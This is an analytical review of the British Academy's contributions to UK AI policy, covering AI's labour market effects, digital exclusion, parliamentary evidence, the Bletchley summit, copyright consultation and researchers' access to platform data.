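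The consultants' review included a study in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock asked online workers to score tasks against 21 criteria for their suitability for machine learning. Nearly every occupation contained some suitable tasks, very few consisted mainly of them, and high-paid jobs were about as exposed as low-paid ones. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues expected AI to reorganise most jobs and eliminate few. The Royal Society and British Academy left this study out of the synthesis and wrote of "strong consensus" that lower-paid and lower-skilled jobs were more at risk. They did mention Richard and Daniel Susskind's argument that clients may care more about accurate legal advice than about getting it from a human, which looks stronger now than it did in 2018.

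Newer British research has reversed the ranking. The Department for Education's *The impact of AI on UK jobs and training* (2023) found that professional jobs were more exposed to AI than others, particularly in finance, law and business management, and that London was the most exposed region. The 2018 map of risk is therefore no longer safe to use for planning. The finding does not show that London will lose more jobs than Mansfield, because AI may help exposed workers rather than replace them.

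The clearest signs of harm so far are among people starting their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records and found a 13 per cent relative fall in employment since late 2022 among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held up. For Britain, *Generative AI and Labor Market Outcomes* (Klein Teeselink, 2025) found that firms whose staff were more exposed to AI had cut employment by about 4.5 per cent, and junior posts by about 5.8 per cent. Frontier Economics had reported in 2018 that workers under 20 were at higher risk, though it attributed the risk to their doing more manual work and giving less advice.

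*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), however, found almost no effect on earnings or hours in Danish records. AI is also unlikely to explain the whole fall in junior hiring, because interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023 and British employers have paid higher national insurance since April 2025. The American result is harder to dismiss, because it compares young workers with older ones in the same occupations and accounts for shocks to individual firms.

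The claim that AI would disrupt work without ending it fits the evidence up to 2025. But that evidence mostly predates AI agents that can finish long pieces of work with little supervision, and the claim could still fail. It would be most likely to fail if AI makes further automation easier to invent, a condition Frontier Economics described. In that case, Acemoglu and Restrepo's model predicts that fewer people will work in the long run and that workers' share of income will fall. This was a side case in 2018, but it deserves more weight now that AI writes software, including software used to build more AI.

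The finding that gains arrive slowly is also less certain than it was. Frontier Economics noted that the average lag between a technology's invention and its adoption had shrunk from over 60 years for the telephone to 14 for the personal computer. ChatGPT passed a million users in less than a week. Firms still need time to reorganise around a new tool, though. According to government evidence to the Commons committee, 68 per cent of large companies had adopted at least one AI technology, compared with 15 per cent of small ones.

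### Good work and who gets retrained

After 2018 the Academy shifted its focus from the number of jobs to their quality. Its *AI and the future of work* describes a partnership with UCL. Between April and November 2021, the partners held roundtables and interviews with people from policy, business, technology, research and civil society. They asked what "good work" looks like, how AI affects equality at work, especially racial equality, and how to involve people who feel that technology is something done to them. They also published briefing papers and a podcast in which guests from PwC and the Trades Union Congress discussed good and bad uses of AI by employers.

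In July 2022 UCL and the Academy sent evidence to the Commons committee's inquiry into the labour market. They supported skills training but warned that it could widen inequality, since graduates and professionals already get more of it than others. They wanted vulnerable groups to learn how AI works as well as how to use it, so that they could influence how employers introduce it. This is a practical improvement on the 2018 advice, because a broader school curriculum does not help adults, and the committee heard that about three-quarters of the workforce of 2032 was already in work.

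The committee devoted a paragraph of its report to the joint submission, then called for a new strategy on data poverty and digital skills. It also recommended that employers assess the impact of new workplace technology and that workers have a right to consultation when that technology would monitor them or significantly change their jobs. These proposals are close to what UCL and the Academy wanted, but the committee published well over 100 written submissions, and unions and the Institute for the Future of Work had made similar points. The committee suggested the government's data protection bill as one way to make the new duties law, but the bill fell when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election.

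The Academy held a panel on good work in October 2023, shortly before the AI Safety Summit. In November 2024 it brought officials, Fellows and other experts together with Skills England. The summary by the British Academy (2025) lists three subjects: lessons from earlier changes in technology, future pressures such as an ageing population, and how to map the spread of AI and AI skills across the country. The third may be the most useful, because nobody can direct training well without evidence on how employers are using AI and how workers' tasks have changed. Frontier Economics reported in 2018 that this evidence was limited.

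### Technology and inequality

In early 2022 the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on science, asked the Academy how government could support access to important technologies without entrenching inequality. Helen Margetts, a political scientist at Oxford, David Hand, a statistician at Imperial College London, and James Nazroo, a sociologist at Manchester, worked on the year-long project with an official from the Office. They examined digital inequality, which covers unequal access to technology, skill in using it and benefit from it. AI skills, for example, are of little use to someone who cannot afford broadband.

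The project built an online collection of evidence and held three roundtables in November 2022 with local councils, central government departments and businesses. The British Academy's *Technology and Inequality Roundtable Series* (2023) records the discussions without naming the speakers. It cites an estimate that more than 10 million people in the UK lacked basic digital skills.

Participants described how poverty and digital exclusion make each other worse. A household short of money gives up its broadband. It then loses access to cheaper deals, online services and many job adverts, which leaves it poorer and less able to pay for a connection. Companies offer cheaper "social tariffs" for people on low incomes, but participants said that these were badly advertised and still too expensive for some. Living in a remote area can add to the problem, because providers see little profit in building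 networks there. People also move in and out of exclusion as technologies change and old skills stop being enough, so a single round of training will not solve it.

This account is plausible, and it comes partly from people who run digital inclusion services. But a roundtable cannot measure how strong each link is, so ministers cannot use it to judge whether a pound spent on broadband would reduce poverty more than an extra pound in benefit payments.

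The participants' suggestions fell into a few groups:

- **Local delivery:** councils should design services with local charities and community groups, which know the people concerned, and should have the money for permanent digital inclusion teams.
- **National support:** central government should agree one definition of digital exclusion, map what councils are doing, connect their teams, and update a digital inclusion strategy that dated from 2014.
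- **Cheaper access:** government could use the VAT on broadband to pay for a digital inclusion fund, or share the cost of discounts with the industry. Businesses could give used devices to people who need them.
- **Better data:** departments and councils should share more of what they know about where exclusion is worst.

Participants disagreed about treating broadband as a utility like water. Supporters thought this could guarantee every household a basic connection, while others feared the effect on an industry where the technology changes quickly. Manchester City Council had built an index of digital exclusion across the city, but participants pointed out that an index cannot explain why a particular person is offline, and that some councils lacked the resources to make one.

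The strongest links to government use are the commission itself and the second roundtable, which officials from several departments attended, including those responsible for benefits and tax. The British Academy says the project's insights informed a review of policy options, but does not name a decision that followed. In February 2025 the government published a Digital Inclusion Action Plan, which replaced the 2014 approach. By then the Commons committee had asked for a strategy on data poverty, and a Lords committee had criticised the lack of an up-to-date plan for digital exclusion, so the roundtables were one source of pressure among several.

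## What has the Academy told Parliament and government about AI?

Since 2017 the British Academy has sent evidence on data and AI to committees of both Houses of Parliament, answered consultations from the government and from Ofcom, and held roundtables with officials on AI regulation, AI for the public good and AI skills. Its own positions are mostly general. It says that AI should serve society, and that the public and the SHAPE disciplines should have a say in it from the start. The more specific proposals, such as a mandatory human role in AI decisions, came from roundtable participants, whose views the Academy published without adopting them.

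### Evidence to the House of Lords

The House of Lords appointed its Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 29 June 2017, the day after the two academies published their report on data governance. The committee's *Call for evidence* (2017) set a deadline of 6 September and a limit of six sides of A4. It covered the pace of technological change, the effects on society, public perceptions, ethics and the role of government, according to the UK Parliament's *Lords Artificial Intelligence Committee publishes written evidence*, which reported 207 submissions at that stage. The committee's final list of witnesses shows that the Academy gave written evidence (AIC0213) but no oral evidence.

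The Academy's influence on the committee is easier to trace through the joint report than through this submission. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *AI in the UK* (2018) lists the joint report among five recent publications that the committee had tried to build on, because AI systems both consume and produce data. The minister Matt Hancock cited the fertility regulator as a model for the planned Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, and the committee warned against accidentally creating another regulator.

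In the recommendation closest to the Academy's interests, the committee told the government not to expand computing in schools at the expense of the arts and humanities, since the skills those subjects teach would probably matter more in a world with AI. The committee cited other witnesses for this concern, so it could have reached this conclusion without the Academy. These witnesses included Andrew Orlowski, an editor at the technology site The Register, whose children studied algorithms every week and history once or twice a term, and Miles Berry, a lecturer who had helped to design the computing curriculum.

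The committee had planned to discuss who owns data, but switched to "data control" after hearing from several experts. The academies' seminar did not turn against data ownership until six months after the committee reported.

The British Academy (2018) issued a statement on the day of the report, in which its chief executive, Alun Evans, welcomed the committee's ethical principles and connected them with the joint report's idea of human flourishing. He also welcomed the committee's comments on the arts and humanities, and argued that graduates in these subjects have the flexibility and creativity that an uncertain labour market will need. Evans did not comment on the committee's main conclusion about regulation, that AI-specific rules were not yet appropriate and that existing regulators should deal with AI in their own sectors. The government later took much the same approach.

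The British Academy's *Responses to consultations* lists a submission on 25 January 2022 to the Commons Science and Technology Committee's inquiry "The right to privacy: digital data". The entry does not summarise the argument. The next AI-related entry is the joint evidence with UCL on the labour market, from July 2022.

### The roundtable before the white paper

The Academy met the Office for AI in February 2022, while officials were drafting a white paper on regulation. Invitees included Fellows and experts from the other national academies and professional bodies. They received nine questions in advance, including what powers regulators might need, what technical standards could do and what the white paper's top priority should be.

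The most useful part of the discussion compared two ways to regulate AI. The British Academy's summary says that product-oriented regulation treats an AI product like the equivalent product without AI, while process-oriented regulation treats it as something distinct. Suppose a hospital buys software that looks for cancer in scans. A medical regulator used to ordinary devices would test the software exhaustively and then freeze its design. This works badly if the software keeps learning, because after a few months the hospital is no longer using the version that the regulator tested. Under a process-oriented approach, the regulator would start from the hazards that AI brings to this setting and could check how the developer manages them with each update. Participants also saw that such rules can keep small companies out of a market if introduced late.

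The group therefore wanted regulation with a "horizontal" part, covering what AI systems have in common across the economy, and a "vertical" part for each sector. They agreed that good rules can help innovators, just as safety certification helps manufacturers sell aircraft by making people willing to board them. They also warned that a few cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, could gain control of the computing power, data and training services that everyone else depends on, and thought the Competition and Markets Authority should address this. They also suggested requiring professionals in fields such as health and law to state the values that guide their AI systems.

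The white paper, published in March 2023, set five principles for all sectors and left existing regulators to apply them, with no new law at first. The roundtable had favoured a similar combination, but the Lords committee had already proposed shared principles and existing regulators in 2018. The roundtable may have strengthened the case for an approach that was already likely. Some participants had wanted a compulsory human role in AI decisions, but none of the five principles required one.

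The Academy's list of responses includes neither an answer to the white paper nor a submission to the inquiry that led to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024). This is weak evidence that the Academy did not respond to either, because the list also omits its evidence to the Lords.

### The Bletchley summit

The second roundtable, on 12 October 2023, brought together researchers and DSIT officials three weeks before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The government had focused the summit on the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Participants thought this was too narrow. According to the British Academy's note, they feared that if ministers concentrated on "speculative, long-term risks", the public would conclude that nobody was dealing with present ones, such as disinformation, cybercrime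 and biased systems.

They also wanted the government to find out which benefits people would value, such as better social housing or easier access to healthcare. They doubted that Britain would lead the world in AI innovation but thought it could lead in safety and responsibility. Because the bill on online harms had taken several years, they wanted regulators to have the expertise and powers to act faster on AI. Only a few companies, most of them based abroad, could afford to train large language models, so regulation would have to take account of monopolies.

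The concern about public confidence is reasonable, but the note cites no survey showing that talk of long-term risk makes people feel neglected. Calling these risks speculative, as many people did in 2023, is harder to defend in late 2026, when AI agents finish long tasks with little supervision. The distinction between near-term and long-term risk has also become less clear.

After the summit, the Academy took a position of its own in *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*, which it signed with the Royal Society, the Royal Academy of Engineering and the Academy of Medical Sciences. The four academies called for systems to mitigate both the immediate effects of AI and longer-term concerns about existential risk. This view is more balanced than the one in the Academy's roundtable note, although the statement still gives more space to near-term risks, on the grounds that they could erode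 trust and slow the adoption of useful technology.

The academies also promised to champion "comprehensive AI safety standards", but did not say what the standards should require, who should enforce them or whether Parliament should make them law. They offered experts to help later summits and new safety bodies watch for risks. None of their requests was specific enough for anyone to check later whether the government had met it.

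### Copyright and AI

In December 2024 the government asked how the law should treat the books, images, music and other works that companies copy to train AI models. It set out four options, which would affect the Academy's aims differently.

| Option | What it would mean for AI developers | Likely effect on the Academy's aims |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the law alone | Continued uncertainty about what they may copy | Leaves licensing unclear |
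| Require licences in all cases | They must get permission before training on a work | Helps creators' income, but could make some research dearer |
| Broad data mining exception | They may copy works without permission | Makes research easier, but weakens creators' bargaining position |
| Exception with an opt-out | They may copy unless the rights holder objects, and must be more open about their sources | Depends on whether creators can opt out in practice |

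Ministers preferred the last option. The British Academy (2025) chose none of the options in its response, dated 10 March 2025, almost two weeks after the consultation closed. It complained that the consultation had missed the most important issues and listed three of its own. It said the government should remove obstacles to high-quality research and education, and clarify licensing, with transparency as an essential part. It also wanted the government to improve creators' incomes and recognise their moral rights where appropriate (for example, the right to be named as the author). Finally, it asked the government to develop a wider conversation with the Academy and similar institutions.

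The Academy is probably cautious because it speaks for people on both sides. A broad exception would help a linguist who wants to analyse a million novels but might hurt a historian whose books earn royalties, and some Fellows do both kinds of work. British law already lets people copy works for non-commercial data analysis if they have lawful access to them, so the consultation mattered most for commercial AI. But universities often work with companies, and it can be hard to tell where non-commercial research ends. The Academy's response doesn't explain which obstacles its researchers still face or whether a new exception would remove them.

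Other academics gave more direct answers than the Academy, whose own response stayed general. Lees and Pavis (2025), writing for a network of researchers, AI developers and creative businesses, said in *Response to the Intellectual Property Office consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* that the government's preferred option was unlikely to meet its objectives in its current form. Kretschmer, Meletti and colleagues (2025) responded for CREATe, a national centre for copyright research, in *Copyright and AI*, which they based on evidence the centre had published or reviewed. They thanked the British Academy, among others, for an early exchange of views.

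In the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, Parliament then required ministers to report on the subject. The UK government published its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* on 18 March 2026. Two days later, Lindsay responded for the advertising industry's professional body in *IPA responds to Government report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*. He agreed with the proposal to shelve the exception that ministers had originally preferred, but was disappointed that they still needed more time. The delay gives some support to the Academy's view that the problem was wider than the consultation allowed. However, the Academy had not opposed the exception, so its response probably wasn't why ministers backed away from it.

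### Researchers' access to platform data

The Academy was much more concrete about the data social media companies hold. Ofcom asked for evidence for a report, required by the Online Safety Act, on how independent researchers get information from online services. The British Academy (2025) based its response, dated 15 January, on three workshops it held in 2024 with researchers, officials and companies.

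Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a video app shows more self-harm material to teenagers who have already watched some. The Academy's evidence describes several ways to get data, and each has problems in a case like this:

- **Scraping:** a program can copy public posts from the site, but these do not show what each teenager saw. It may also break the platform's terms of service. The Academy cited action by Meta in 2021 against an American research group.
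- **A research interface:** some companies let approved researchers request data directly. They can also close the service or start charging for it halfway through a project.
- **Data donation:** teenagers could hand over their own viewing histories, which would come closest to answering the question, though volunteers may differ from other users.
- **Working inside the company:** this can open up better data, but it may compromise the researcher's independence. Such places also tend to go to senior academics, especially those in the United States.

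Even data that a company supplies willingly may be wrong or incomplete, and the Academy gave the example of an inaccurate dataset from Meta. Some schemes also require a complete research plan before they release any data, which rules out exploratory work that can reveal unexpected patterns.

The Academy also explained that the companies worry about users' privacy, security, commercial secrets and damage to their own reputation if someone misuses the data. They pass requests to their lawyers, who tend to be cautious.

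The Academy's main remedy was a larger role for trusted data institutions, which act as intermediaries between companies and researchers. These institutions can vet researchers, provide secure computing and record who looks at which data. The Academy pointed to OpenSAFELY, a platform for analysing health records, and Smart Data Research UK, a publicly funded programme. It also wanted regular forums for companies, officials and researchers, and a consistent message from government, which had presented data both as a way to become an "innovation superpower" and as an online safety issue.

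This is good practical advice, drawn from people who have tried to get the data, but it depends on data holders being willing to cooperate with an intermediary. The NHS has reasons to support research on patient records, while a platform may have little to gain from a study of whether it harms teenagers. The Academy asked for legislation to make data laws and standards clearer, but not for a duty on platforms to hand over data. The European Union's Digital Services Act had already put such a duty on the largest platforms.

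The response also appears hastily drafted. It recommends using the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, which had fallen eight months earlier. In the answer about the role of third parties, a sentence on research councils breaks off midway and continues with the Academy's text on copyright, including its complaint about the other consultation.

Parliament has since gone further than the Academy asked. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers make regulations requiring online services to provide information for research into online safety. Campaigners and peers had pressed for this kind of access, but the Academy's response does not mention such a power.

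### Principles for a good digital society

The Academy commissioned discussion papers from across the SHAPE disciplines for the first stage of its Digital Society plan, on possibilities. For the second stage, on principles, it issued a call for evidence to map those that governments, researchers, companies and civil society already use for good digital or AI policy, design and innovation, in Britain and internationally.

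Mapping existing principles is a sensible place to start, because there are already many. The two academies proposed four in 2017, the Lords committee five in 2018 and the white paper another five in 2023. As with the 2017 set, it is hard to decide what to do when two good principles conflict. In the example above, openness would favour giving researchers the viewing histories, but privacy would count against it. The third stage, on processes for applying principles, is therefore likely to be more useful to officials than another list.

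None of the formal responses the Academy listed between its copyright response and May 2026 has AI in the title. Most concern universities, immigration, the BBC and schools. The Academy has continued to work on AI in other ways. For example, Skills England has published findings from six national workshops on AI skills, the first stage of an Academy innovation fellowship.

The Academy's 2018 statement, the joint summit statement and the two responses from 2025 all leave open the largest question in UK AI policy, which is whether Parliament should pass a general AI act. Britain has no such act, and regulators mostly apply laws that Parliament wrote for other purposes. Lord Holmes of Richmond, who sat on the 2018 committee that thought AI-specific regulation premature, called for a cross-sector AI bill "now" in a Lords debate on 4 June 2026 (Hansard, 2026). The prime minister, Andy Burnham,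 has indicated that international principles should come before a British bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).
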